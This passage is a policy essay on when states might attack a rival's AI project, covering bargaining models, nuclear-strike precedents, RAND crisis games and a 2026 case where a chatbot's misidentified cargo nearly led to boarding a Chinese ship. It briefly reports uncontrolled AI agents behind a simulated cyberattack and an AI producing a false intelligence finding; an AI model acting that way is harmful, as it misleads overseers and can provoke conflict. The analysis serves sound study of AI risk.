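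The hawks have a stronger case when they point to conduct. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had kept access to the networks of energy, water and transport companies. The agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing for sabotage, because the targets held little worth spying on. The hacking tools alone could not have shown this. Even so, the hackers might have been preparing to start a war or, like State B, to retaliate if one came.

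Jervis pointed out in a 1976 book that concessions which calm a frightened state will encourage an aggressive one, as Britain's concessions to Hitler did in the 1930s. Whether it is worse to trust an aggressive rival or to threaten a frightened one depends partly on how quickly a state can recover from the mistake. If a follower can copy the leader's advances within months, a government that wrongly trusts its rival has time to change course, and the greater danger is setting off a needless spiral of escalation. If a hidden lead could become permanent, the government might never recover from misplaced trust. The argument for a hard line is therefore strongest if one side can gain a permanent lead, but that assumption is also the least certain part of the argument.

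## When would a state attack a rival's AI project instead of waiting?

A state has a reason to attack a rival's AI project if it expects to lose a great deal of power quickly and permanently, and believes that an attack would prevent the loss without bringing more harm on itself than it can bear. These conditions will seldom all hold between two nuclear powers. But hidden acceleration matters because a state can have a reason to attack without being certain that the loss is coming.

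### Why rational states fight at all

War destroys things both sides could have kept. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. One has a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. The stronger state can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a war and the weaker one 40 − 10 = 30. Any deal that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than fighting, so it is odd that states ever fight.

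The standard explanation comes from James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which finds two convincing reasons why rational leaders might miss such a deal: private information and commitment problems.

Leaders have private information about their own strength and reason to lie about it. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had excellent intelligence on Russian weaknesses and knew how much its own army had improved. It could not use this knowledge to win concessions, because the Russians would have dismissed a boast, and a detailed explanation would have given away the war plan.

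A government that has secretly accelerated its AI research would struggle to convince a rival of its true pace. If its laboratories were working three times as fast as before, it might exaggerate the speedup to win concessions or play it down to avoid an attack. The rival knows both motives and will discount whatever it hears. To prove the truth, the government would have to allow inspections that would also help the rival catch up.

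A commitment problem arises when a bargain fails because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it. A state that is about to grow much stronger can sincerely promise not to exploit its strength, but once it is stronger it can still demand more, and the other side will have to give way. A declining state that foresees this may prefer to fight while its chances are better, even if it knows exactly how strong both sides are and what they want.

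Fearon adds that a declining state may attack even if it does not expect to be invaded, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. The United States fought Iraq over Kuwait in 1991 although Iraq was never going to invade America. Fearon thinks American leaders wanted to stop Iraq from gaining a hold over the world's oil. Nuclear weapons are therefore less reassuring in an AI race. They may deter conquest, but a country that had fallen far behind could still expect worse terms on trade, technology and perhaps Taiwan.

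*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on LessWrong, applies both mechanisms to superintelligence and treats the commitment problem as more important. That seems right, because the leader could open all its laboratories to inspection and still be unable to guarantee how it would act later. The two problems also compound each other, because a state that can't see how fast its rival is progressing can't tell how long it has before the rival's promises become worthless.

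Some people would add a third reason, that superintelligence is a prize nobody can share. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows why fighting over an indivisible prize is also a commitment problem. Two states could avoid the losses of war by holding a lottery for the prize, with each state given the same chance of winning as it would have in a war. They don't do this because the loser would refuse to hand over the prize.

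### A condition for preventive war

Powell finds that bargaining breaks down when power shifts too far and too fast for the rising state to compensate the declining one. A small model similar to Fearon's and Powell's gives a rough estimate of how likely that shift must be for a state to attack instead of waiting.

Two states divide a prize worth 1 a year. The declining state values next year's share at d times this year's, so the whole prize for ever is worth 1/(1 − d) today. If it goes to war now, it wins the whole prize for ever with probability p, gets nothing otherwise, and pays a one-off cost c. War is therefore worth

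p/(1 − d) − c.

If it waits, there is a probability q that its chance of winning a war will fall by D next year and stay there. On average, a war next year would be worth (p − qD)/(1 − d) − c. Assume that the rival will set the terms from then on and will offer just enough to avoid a war. The most it can do to keep the peace now is hand over this year's entire prize, so waiting is worth at most

1 + d[(p − qD)/(1 − d) − c].

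War pays when the first expression is larger than the second, which simplifies to

p + dqD/(1 − d) > 1 + (1 − d)c.

With q = 1, this is the condition in Fearon's article.

If p = 0.5, d = 0.9, D = 0.3 and c = 2, war today is worth 3. War next year would be worth nothing if the shift had happened and 3 if it hadn't. If the shift has probability q, waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 3 × (1 − q), or 3.7 − 2.7q. War today is therefore the better choice once q is above about 0.26. The declining state could think there was nearly a 74% chance that nothing would change and still do better by attacking, even if its rival had offered it everything for a year.

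These numbers are only illustrative. D is a fall in the chance of winning a war, and nobody knows how to convert months of AI progress into such a fall. The model also assumes that both states care only about average outcomes, that a war settles the dispute permanently, that the shift happens next year or not at all, and that victory prevents the shift.

The speed of the fall makes a large difference. If the same 30-point fall took ten years, at three points a year, the declining state would never gain by attacking, even if it were certain of the fall. In the first year, waiting would be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 3.43, against 3 for war. Because each year's loss would be small, the rival could concede enough each year to prevent an attack. A hidden speedup that compressed the ten years into one would remove the opportunity for these yearly concessions.

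The cost of war and the terms of the later peace matter just as much. The formula assumes that the declining state can get something by threatening war after the shift. In this example, that threat becomes worthless at c = 2. If war costs more than that, the state gets nothing after the shift, since it can give up the prize without a fight. The threshold for q then rises steeply.

The assumption that the rival will leave its opponent with only the bare minimum may also be too pessimistic. Powell points out that the rising state can credibly promise its opponent everything except what it could win by fighting. If both sides have equal war costs, the thresholds for q are as follows.

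| Cost of war to each side | If the rival later offers the bare minimum | If it keeps only what it could win by fighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 54% |
| 1 | 22% | 89% |
| 2 | 26% | War never pays |
| 3 | 44% | War never pays |
| 4 | War never pays | War never pays |

The whole prize is worth 10, so with these numbers no state would start a war that it expected to cost 4, or 40% of the prize. At a cost of 2, the decision depends entirely on the kind of peace the declining state expects.

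Powell's own model of preventive war measures the damage from fighting as a share of the prize, f. If both states are very patient, war is worthwhile when D(1 − f) > f. With D = 0.3, the war must destroy less than 23% of the prize. Since D can't be more than 1, a war that destroyed over half of the prize could never meet the condition, which rules out a deliberate nuclear war.

But it does not rule out risking a nuclear war. If a leader thought that an attack had a 10% chance of ending in total destruction and would otherwise do little damage, f would be about 0.1 and the condition would hold. This fits AI only loosely, because a raid on some data centres wouldn't decide who got the whole prize. Still, the greater danger is that a government will choose a limited attack and underestimate the chance of escalation, not that it will choose nuclear war.

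History supports a modest version of the theory: fear of decline has probably made war more likely in combination with other causes. The historian A.J.P. Taylor went further and thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In Fearon's more cautious account of 1914, German leaders were readier to risk a war because they feared Russia's growing army, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

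### Wars over suspected arming

In Fearon's model, power shifts without any government choosing it, as it might through economic growth. But governments usually have to decide to arm, and a rival can try to stop them. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) adds that decision to the model. Arming is expensive and takes time to increase a state's power. If a rival can see it happening, the rival can threaten to attack before the weapons are ready. Arming would then waste money, so no state does it, and peace holds however large the possible shift in power.

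If a state can hide that it is arming, it may be tempted to finish in secret, before its rival can stop it. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence, so it sometimes attacks a state that wasn't arming.

*What Caused the Iraq War?* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) uses the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as its example. Washington expected an Iraqi nuclear bomb to make Saddam Hussein immune to attack, and it expected few losses in a war fought before he had one. After the attacks of September 2001, the Bush administration was also less confident that its intelligence agencies would spot a threat in time. According to a RAND study of preemptive and preventive attack, American leaders changed their security strategy in those years and promised to strike potential adversaries before they could attack. Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, but their results were ambiguous.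 Saddam could not prove that he had no programme, and he did not entirely want to, because some ambiguity helped him against Iran.

Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly held that the United States should treat a 1% chance of such a threat as a certainty. The condition above shows when so small a chance could be enough to justify an attack. Suppose the attacker is almost sure to win now (p = 0.95), a bomb would take away nearly all of that advantage (D = 0.9), and losses from war would be small (c = 0.1). With d still at 0.9, the threshold for q is about 0.7%, so a strong state facing a weak one needs hardly any evidence. The threshold is many times higher between roughly equal powers, for whom losses from war would be large.

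North Korea had a nuclear weapons programme, but the United States did not attack it. Debs and Monteiro argue that North Korea could have responded by bombarding South Korea with conventional weapons, and that a North Korean bomb would change relatively little because Washington already had few good options against the country.

The political scientist David Lake accepts much of this account but thinks it treats both governments as too rational. Washington neglected the likely cost of the war and ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its weapons programmes, and Saddam misjudged American resolve. Debs and Monteiro reply that their theory doesn't need to explain why the Bush administration feared an Iraqi bomb so much, only how it acted given that fear. This is a fair defence, but it makes the theory less useful for prediction. To apply it to AI, an analyst would have to know the leaders' own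 estimates of D and c, and leaders who want a war may skew those estimates to justify it.

Hidden acceleration only partly fits the Debs and Monteiro model. A speedup in research is an investment that rivals might not see until it was complete, and a laboratory that was not speeding up would struggle to prove it, as Saddam struggled to prove that he was not arming. But governments arm because of their rivals, and a credible threat can make arming pointless, whereas AI companies automate their research mainly because it is profitable. A threat would therefore have to outweigh the profits or persuade the government to stop the companies. Even if rivals could see each other's research perfectly, this might not keep the peace as it does in the model.

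### What would push leaders towards an attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) applies this tradition to AGI. It examines three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. RAND later published a version as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sets out the study's four variables in his newsletter, Import AI.

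**The expected shift in power.** The RAND version finds that an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state to get there to keep its lead. These factors correspond to D, speed and permanence in the model above. A state that can copy the leading state within months has much less reason to attack, because its loss would be temporary.

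In RAND's exercises with American policy experts, participants who thought that AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough that the government would have had to bypass its usual procedures. The exercises were only games, but they show that the choice of response can depend heavily on a belief about technology that the people choosing can't test.

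**How well an attack would work.** An attack has to stop the shift in power or delay it long enough to matter. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks would achieve this. Bombs could destroy data centres, but they couldn't erase what researchers had learned, and a copy of the AI might survive elsewhere. In the model, the attacker's doubts about whether an attack would work reduce the benefit of fighting without reducing the cost.

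The attacker would have to consider retaliation, the loss of trade and the reaction of its allies. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either of the two leading AI powers would attack, and one main reason is that both have nuclear weapons. They also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a state might do so again if it could see that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. Hiding the acceleration might therefore sometimes delay such an attack.

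A government has more reason to attack if it thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable, because it is then comparing a war now with a later war on worse terms, not with peace. RAND counts excessive demands by the rival as a form of conflict, which fits Fearon's point that a declining state fears the peace it would have to accept later. A crisis over Taiwan that looked likely to end in war would make an attack on AI facilities more tempting, since the attacker would not expect peace even if it held back.

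Import AI concludes from the study that if belief in powerful AI makes attacks more likely, people who explain the technology to governments may increase the danger. Keeping governments ignorant is hardly a solution, because they would discover the stakes late, and a leader who learned of them in a crisis would have no time to check the information.

Patell and Guest note that writers differ enormously on how likely preventive conflict is, and put Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end. Some of this disagreement arises because the writers are considering attacks of different sizes. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage each other's projects, while Burdette and Demelash think a general war is unlikely. Both views could be right, because a state could sabotage a rival's project many times without starting a general war.

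### The state in the lead may attack first

Burdette and Demelash find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. Both sides have a motive to attack, because the follower has already fallen behind and the leader would lose its advantage if the follower caught up. But a state that already had AGI would know that the technology worked, and might have new weapons or cyber tools that made an attack easier. The follower would have to attack a stronger opponent over a technology it had never seen.

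Hidden acceleration may give either side a reason to attack. A follower may think the leader is further ahead than it looks, while a leader may suspect that the follower has a secret project and attack even if its own lead is in fact secure.

American analysts have begun to publicly discuss attacks by the state that leads in AI. One is Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration and wrote a CNAS report on AGI and the superpowers. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, the report urges Washington to begin preparing responses to China's AI development, with options including military strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI system, possibly before the system is finished. Developpez.com's *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des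 frappes militaires* notes that Stokes calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

The Chinese-language news site 华侨网 reports that Stokes wants the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to work out what intelligence would justify such an attack. He concedes that for decades American agencies have not been organised to obtain technological secrets by spying. This is a serious gap, because such an attack depends on a good estimate of q. In the same article, the arms analyst William Hartung calls it extremely reckless to strike data centres because of what China may or may not do with them later. The article also cites an estimate that the United States is months ahead, so the attacker would be the country in the lead.

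The site describes the proposal as a deliberate attempt to turn a contest over technology into a military one, though it notes that a think tank's report is not government policy. An analyst in Beijing could still reasonably raise their estimate of the chance of an American attack.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

No state has yet attacked another's AI research to stop it from reaching AGI. Nuclear programmes are the closest comparison, because they too could suddenly shift the balance of power and rival governments had to judge them from outside.

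| Target | Attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, 1943–44 | Norwegian saboteurs and Allied bombers | Germany lost its supply, but had already stopped expecting a bomb during the war |
| Osirak reactor, Iraq, 1981 | Israel | Iraq moved to a larger, secret programme |
| Iraqi nuclear sites, 1991 | United States and allies | Bombing missed much of the programme, which inspectors later dismantled |
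| Reactor in eastern Syria, 2007 | Israel | Syria did not retaliate and is not known to have rebuilt it |
| Enrichment plant at Natanz, Iran, around 2009–10 | A computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel | About 1,000 centrifuges broke, and enrichment continued |
| Iranian nuclear sites, June 2025 | Israel and the United States | Heavy damage, but inspectors lost track of the enriched uranium |

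In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps used statistics to study attacks on nuclear programmes that governments carried out or seriously considered. They found that a state was more likely to attack, or to consider attacking, if it had fought the other country before, if that country was highly autocratic, and if the two had very different foreign policies. From Washington's point of view, China meets all three conditions, the first because the two armies fought in Korea. But Fuhrmann and Kreps studied programmes in countries without nuclear weapons, so the pattern can't simply be extended to China, which has hundreds of warheads.

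None of the countries in the table had nuclear weapons when the attacks took place. Governments have considered attacking stronger opponents but held back.

- In the late 1940s some American officers and public figures favoured a preventive war against the Soviet Union. President Truman rejected the idea.
- In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered action against China's nuclear programme and asked whether Moscow would help. It showed no interest. A State Department study argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the cost of an attack, and China tested one in October 1964.
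- In 1969, after fighting on the Chinese border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. The reaction was discouraging, and Moscow did not attack.
- In the 1980s India considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but Pakistan could have struck Indian reactors in return.
- In 1994 the Pentagon prepared plans to strike North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. The likely cost of a war in Korea was enormous, and negotiation produced an agreement to freeze the programme.

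The main pattern is that governments attack when they think the target can't hurt them much. The American debate in 1964 over China's nuclear programme also matters for AI. Some officials were very alarmed by the programme, while others thought a bomb would matter less than people feared. The sceptics were largely right, and an attack would have started a war over a shift in power that the United States proved able to tolerate.

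Iran shows how quickly the calculation can change. In 2013 Debs and Monteiro argued that even a limited strike would have serious drawbacks, because key sites were near cities or deep underground, and that Iran would continue its nuclear work afterwards and might speed it up. They expected an Iranian bomb to do less harm than the war. Israel and the United States attacked in 2025, after Israel had badly weakened Iran's air defences and its ally Hezbollah in 2024. The attack fits the theory, because those drawbacks had shrunk, but the change had taken only about a year.

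A government that attacks a programme may know less about it afterwards, because inspectors leave and the survivors hide what remains. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimated before the war that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. Modern Diplomacy's *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2026) points out that the strikes of June 2025 left the location of this stock unresolved. In March 2026 a new campaign hit hardened and dispersed sites that the first had missed, and the uncertainty grew.

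### How an AI project differs as a target

A state that wants to stop a rival's nuclear programme can attack the plants that make fissile material, the uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb. No country can build a bomb without this material, however skilled its physicists are, and the plants are few and slow to replace. Large data centres are the nearest equivalent in an AI project, and they are easier to find than a centrifuge hall inside a mountain. But destroying them may not stop the project, because a laboratory can copy a finished model to another site in hours, and recent progress has depended heavily on algorithms that engineers can remember.

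An attack on data centres would therefore only delay a rival, but a delay matters more when research is faster. Suppose a laboratory is progressing at three times its old pace while the attacker's own laboratories continue at the old pace. A raid that stopped the laboratory for six months would set it back by 18 months of normal progress. Once the laboratory had repaired the damage, though, the gap would widen again by two months of normal progress every month. The attacker would have to strike repeatedly or use the pause to catch up, and the victim would have strong reasons to hide its chips and retaliate.

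Data centres also serve hospitals, banks and millions of ordinary customers, but this may not protect them from attack. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. Those strikes took place in wartime and hit facilities in smaller countries, so they are little evidence of whether a nuclear power would bomb another's data centres in peacetime. They do make it harder to assume that states will leave data centres alone.

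A government that wants to attack a rival's nuclear weapons program has a rough deadline, because attacking becomes far more dangerous once the rival has a usable bomb. An AI project has no such deadline. The United States and China could already retaliate with nuclear weapons, whatever their laboratories achieve. A worried government might keep postponing an attack because no moment is clearly the last chance, or it might decide on thin evidence that it must attack now. It might also choose covert sabotage, which is less risky than bombing if the victim can't identify the culprit. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, includes assassination and cyberattacks among the methods that could remain hidden.

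States have usually attacked nuclear programmes because they feared what a particular enemy would do with the bomb. With AI, a government might also fear that its rival will lose control of the system. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty based on that fear. It would allow members to take "Protective Actions" against a state that was developing superintelligence, including narrowly targeted airstrikes if all diplomacy had failed. Members would have to stop these actions once the threat was gone.

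This motive changes the bargain as well as the target. A rising state can try to buy off a rival that fears for its share of the gains by offering it a larger share, but all it can offer a government that expects the project to kill everyone is to stop. The agreement states the threat openly so that no government misjudges it, and Debs and Monteiro's theory supports this approach as long as members can see who is building what. If a project can speed up in secret, the members might bomb a country that had kept the agreement.

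## What happens in a crisis when a rival seems close to runaway AI self-improvement?

No such crisis has happened yet, but theory, war games and older crises suggest how one might go wrong. A government that suspected an intelligence explosion in a rival state would have to decide whether to act on poor evidence, and each side could mistake the other's precautions for preparations to attack. Whether they went to war would depend largely on crisis stability, which is how little either side would gain by striking first.

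### How fear of attack feeds on itself

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling imagines a homeowner who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the homeowner is about to, and the homeowner may shoot because he can see that the burglar thinks so. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Each side's fear of being struck gives it a reason to strike, and that gives the other side more to fear.

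How far the fear grows depends on how strongly it affects what people do. Suppose each government starts with a 5% fear that the other will attack for reasons of its own, and that each percentage point of fear makes the frightened side b points more likely to attack. If both governments understand this, the chance of attack that each one fears settles at

5/(1 − b) per cent.

If b is 0.5, the fear rises from 5% to 7.5%, then to 8.75%, and levels off at 10%. If b is 0.9, it levels off at 50%, although neither government is any more aggressive.

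A state whose weapons would survive a first strike can wait, so the incentive to strike first is weak, but it is strong when the first strike might disarm the victim. A lead in AI could therefore make a crisis more dangerous even if it only seemed to threaten a rival's submarines or its ability to send launch orders.

A crisis over AI research would begin a little differently from Schelling's. At first the follower fears the leader's future strength, which gives it a motive for preventive attack. The leader can guess this, so it fears an attack soon and may prepare a preemptive one, to hit the follower's forces before they can act. Each side then fears that the other will strike first, and the follower still fears being overtaken.

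RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race between the United States and China as a game. In the simplest version, both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, so both choose sabotage. Adding wonder weapons, repeated rounds or preemptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated rounds is surprising because repetition often helps players cooperate in such games. All these results depend on the payoffs the modeller chooses, and the real payoffs are unknown.

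### What a suspected intelligence explosion adds

The follower may believe its chance to act is disappearing. It might be able to disrupt the leader's project this month but not in three months, when better AI could be defending the leader's networks. Michael Mazarr of RAND notes that a state which reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it could prevent the attack. If so, both states have a reason to hurry, the follower to decide whether to act and the leader to finish its project.

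President Kennedy had more time over Cuba in October 1962. He and his advisers argued in secret for almost a week, and several who had first wanted air strikes came to support a naval blockade. They also had photographs of the Soviet missiles and a rough idea of when the missiles would be ready to fire. A government worried about a rival's AI research would probably have no comparable evidence or timeline.

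There is also no agreed sign that an intelligence explosion has begun. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that intelligence about a rival's AI is unlikely to be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for when to attack. He and colleagues had earlier warned that threats to attack over such unclear evidence could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

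False alarms would be common even if the intelligence were quite good. Suppose runaway self-improvement is under way in 1% of the cases an agency examines, and the agency raises the alarm in 90% of those cases and 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 cases, it would give 90 correct warnings and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its warnings would be right. Agreement from a second agency would raise that figure to about 77% if it had the same accuracy and entirely separate sources, but would leave it at 15% if it had only read the first agency's report.

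On these numbers, a government that gets a single warning should nearly always check it before acting. Suppose an attack has a 60% chance of stopping a real intelligence explosion today and no chance in a month, and that a month of checking would establish whether the warning is true. Waiting would lose a successful attack in about 9% of cases (15% × 60%) and avoid a mistaken one in 85%. Attacking at once makes sense only if missing the chance to stop an explosion would be more than nine times as bad as attacking by mistake. But some leaders might believe that about superintelligence, and a month of checking might not settle whether the warning is true.

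The leader's reaction can make a rival more suspicious. If the leader expects sabotage, it may move chips to secret sites, keep its best models unreleased, stop its researchers from publishing and cut safety tests short to finish sooner. These are sensible responses to a threat, but a rival would also expect them if the leader were trying to gain dominance quickly.

Mazarr himself doubts that such a crisis is likely. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, and many of its benefits to take years to turn into power. He thinks leaders on both sides will probably notice this and feel less tempted to attack. He also reads most accounts of Chinese official opinion as showing that experts there see a gradual contest and no approaching moment of strategic defeat. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank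 IAPS, similarly suggests that China would probably have time to notice and respond if the change took months or years. A sudden jump, perhaps from a new algorithm, could catch China unawares, though this would be surprising given how steady progress has been.

Gradual progress is a reason for calm, but it doesn't remove the danger. In the earlier example of a 17-month acceleration, most of the gap opened in the last five months, so a rival that had been watching for a year could still be shocked. And if no single step marks the start of runaway self-improvement, the rival could mistake almost any step for it.

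### One crisis, decision by decision

Suppose an American company is developing a new model in the ordinary way, with no intelligence explosion, and the United States and China are already quarrelling over Taiwan. A crisis could develop like this.

1. The company postpones a release to improve its safeguards and lends the spare chips to its researchers. A Chinese source there reports that the staff are amazed at how fast their work is going. Beijing has to decide what this means. A false belief could start the crisis here, and a second source with separate access could end it.
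2. Beijing decides how to find out more. It could ask Washington, but American officials may not know what the company has achieved, and Beijing might not believe them if they did. It breaks into the company's network instead.
3. The company discovers the intruders, and in the same week a large training run crashes. Washington has to decide whether China sabotaged it. This is the second place where a false belief could enter. Engineers could correct it by tracing the fault, if officials gave them a few days.
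4. Washington decides how to protect the company. It posts guards, moves some of the chips to military bases and forbids the staff to talk to outsiders. Beijing sees a government taking over a project that has succeeded. Washington could reduce the alarm by explaining the measures before it took them.
5. Beijing decides whether to act while it still can. It disables the cooling at two data centres and, because it expects retaliation, sends its mobile missile launchers out of their bases. It could still have waited for better evidence.
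6. Washington sees the launchers move and has to decide whether a nuclear attack is coming. A president who is sure that American weapons would survive can afford to wait. One who thinks new tracking systems could destroy the launchers, but only for the next few hours, may not want to.

Neither government in this scenario wants a war. But by the fifth step, even a full and truthful account of the company's work, correcting the original mistake about its AI research, might not end the crisis, because each side would have real hostile acts to respond to. The best chances to stop the crisis come early, when the evidence is weakest and senior officials may not yet know about it.

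The third step is easy to get wrong because training runs fail often, and anyone looking for sabotage could mistake an ordinary failure for it. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, nearly eight a day, and attributed most of them to faulty hardware.

*How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis exercise that Swaine helped organise for American and Chinese participants. The American team thought its actions signalled restraint, but the Chinese team saw them as preparations for combat.

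The effect of the sabotage in the fifth step would depend on when it happened. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), by Jason Healey and Robert Jervis, argues that whether cyberattacks cause escalation depends on the political situation. In fairly peaceful times they can ease tension, because they let a state retaliate without killing anyone. When war already seems near, the same attack may look like the start of it and push the victim into fighting. A government that had quietly sabotaged its rival for years could therefore badly misjudge how the rival would react to another attack during a crisis.

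### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026 a false intelligence report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. The case shows how quickly a false belief can turn into a military operation when people are under pressure, although it did not involve hidden AI research or guesses about China's progress in AI.

During the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified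 intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report.

Aircraft were in the air and armed troops were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that the account relies on four anonymous sources.

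The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first, because it made the chatbot's mistake look like an ordinary intelligence report without adding any evidence. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, had warned that defence planners might come to rely on fragile AI recommendations whose reasoning they could not inspect. According to CNN, the American military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for checking information that AI produces.

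Intelligence agencies made mistakes like this long before chatbots. In 1993 American officials insisted that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed it for weeks, until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found no such ingredients. China was furious, but there was no war. The source who thought the 2026 boarding could have started a war may therefore have been exaggerating.

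In 2026 the officials could correct the error because the evidence behind it was in their own files. If the report had described a breakthrough in a Chinese laboratory, most of the evidence that could disprove it would have been in China. A ship can be stopped and searched, but an inspector who visited a laboratory might still be unsure how fast its research was moving.

### What players do in crisis games

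RAND runs a series of exercises called Infinite Potential, in which people rehearse crises over advanced AI. RAND describes each exercise as a two-hour discussion among ten to sixteen people, whom it picks for their careers and knowledge. They usually play the senior officials of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. They get initial reports, argue about what to do, receive an update, and then recommend a course of action to the president. In a progress report, RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios, with names such as Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency, and more than 1,400 hours of play. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now says it has run hundreds of simulations.

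The scenario closest to a suspected intelligence explosion is Two Moonshots, which opens with the reports of a huge Chinese AGI programme. In its second turn, an American company announces that it has reached what it regards as AGI and asks for government help. The players had to judge two technical claims they could not check, one from spies and one from a company that wanted support.

RAND found that players' advice depended heavily on what they already feared. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to slow China down or speed up American work. Those who worried more about AI itself were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. Officials with different fears could therefore read the same reports and give a president opposite advice.

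In Robot Insurgency, a game that RAND ran four times, players faced a massive cyberattack on the United States that nobody could trace. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or an AI system acting on its own. About a week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Any retaliation against China in the first turn would have hit the wrong target and created a second crisis during the first. The players asked for backup communications, a response plan written beforehand and a faster way to trace attacks.

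These exercises are good at revealing what officials would want to know and which tools they would lack. RAND recommends games for problems whose important factors people don't yet understand, and Girven gives the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". The exercises can't show how likely a war is. RAND ran Two Moonshots only six times, and the players had a couple of hours and faced no real consequences if they were wrong. RAND's scenario writers also decided what China did, so there was no Chinese team to be alarmed by American moves, and the game could not produce the spiral that Schelling described.

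A different game, Intelligence Rising, does have rival teams play against each other. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), it typically has four teams, which represent technology companies and governments such as the United States and China. Facilitators who oversaw 43 games over four years noticed that a race usually developed between the companies, which stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying an AI system that would transform the world. The game's developers have grown more worried about this.

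This is the most direct evidence that people in the follower's position may choose to attack, but it is weak. Players are said to attack "sometimes", with no rate given, and people playing a game about an AI race may expect a dramatic ending. Swaine's exercise had actual Chinese and American participants, so it is a better guide to how the two sides misread each other, though it was a single exercise.

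### Should Washington rehearse an attack?

In his CNAS report on AGI and the superpowers, Jacob Stokes recommends that Washington hold a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He divides the race into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is about to achieve it, one has it and the other doesn't, and both have it. The choices and risks change with each phase, though the boundaries between them may be unclear.

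The two governments might also disagree about which phase they are in. Washington could believe that both sides were still years from runaway self-improvement while Beijing believed that an American company was about to reach it. Beijing would then treat routine American decisions as the last moves before a breakthrough, and Washington would not understand why Beijing was so alarmed.

The exercise is one of nine recommendations. Stokes also wants the government to track progress towards AGI, keep American technology out of Chinese AI, and prepare to copy or steal AGI if China gets it first. But he also wants a diplomatic channel with Beijing that covers AGI, and he thinks the two countries can't resolve the tension between rivalry and coordination and will have to live with it. A Chinese official who read the list might reasonably pay more attention to the theft and the intervention than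 to the diplomacy.

Rehearsing a crisis need not make an attack more likely. If officials had to say beforehand what evidence would justify a strike, they might realize that they could never expect to have it. They could also practise the decisions that end a crisis, such as waiting for a second source.

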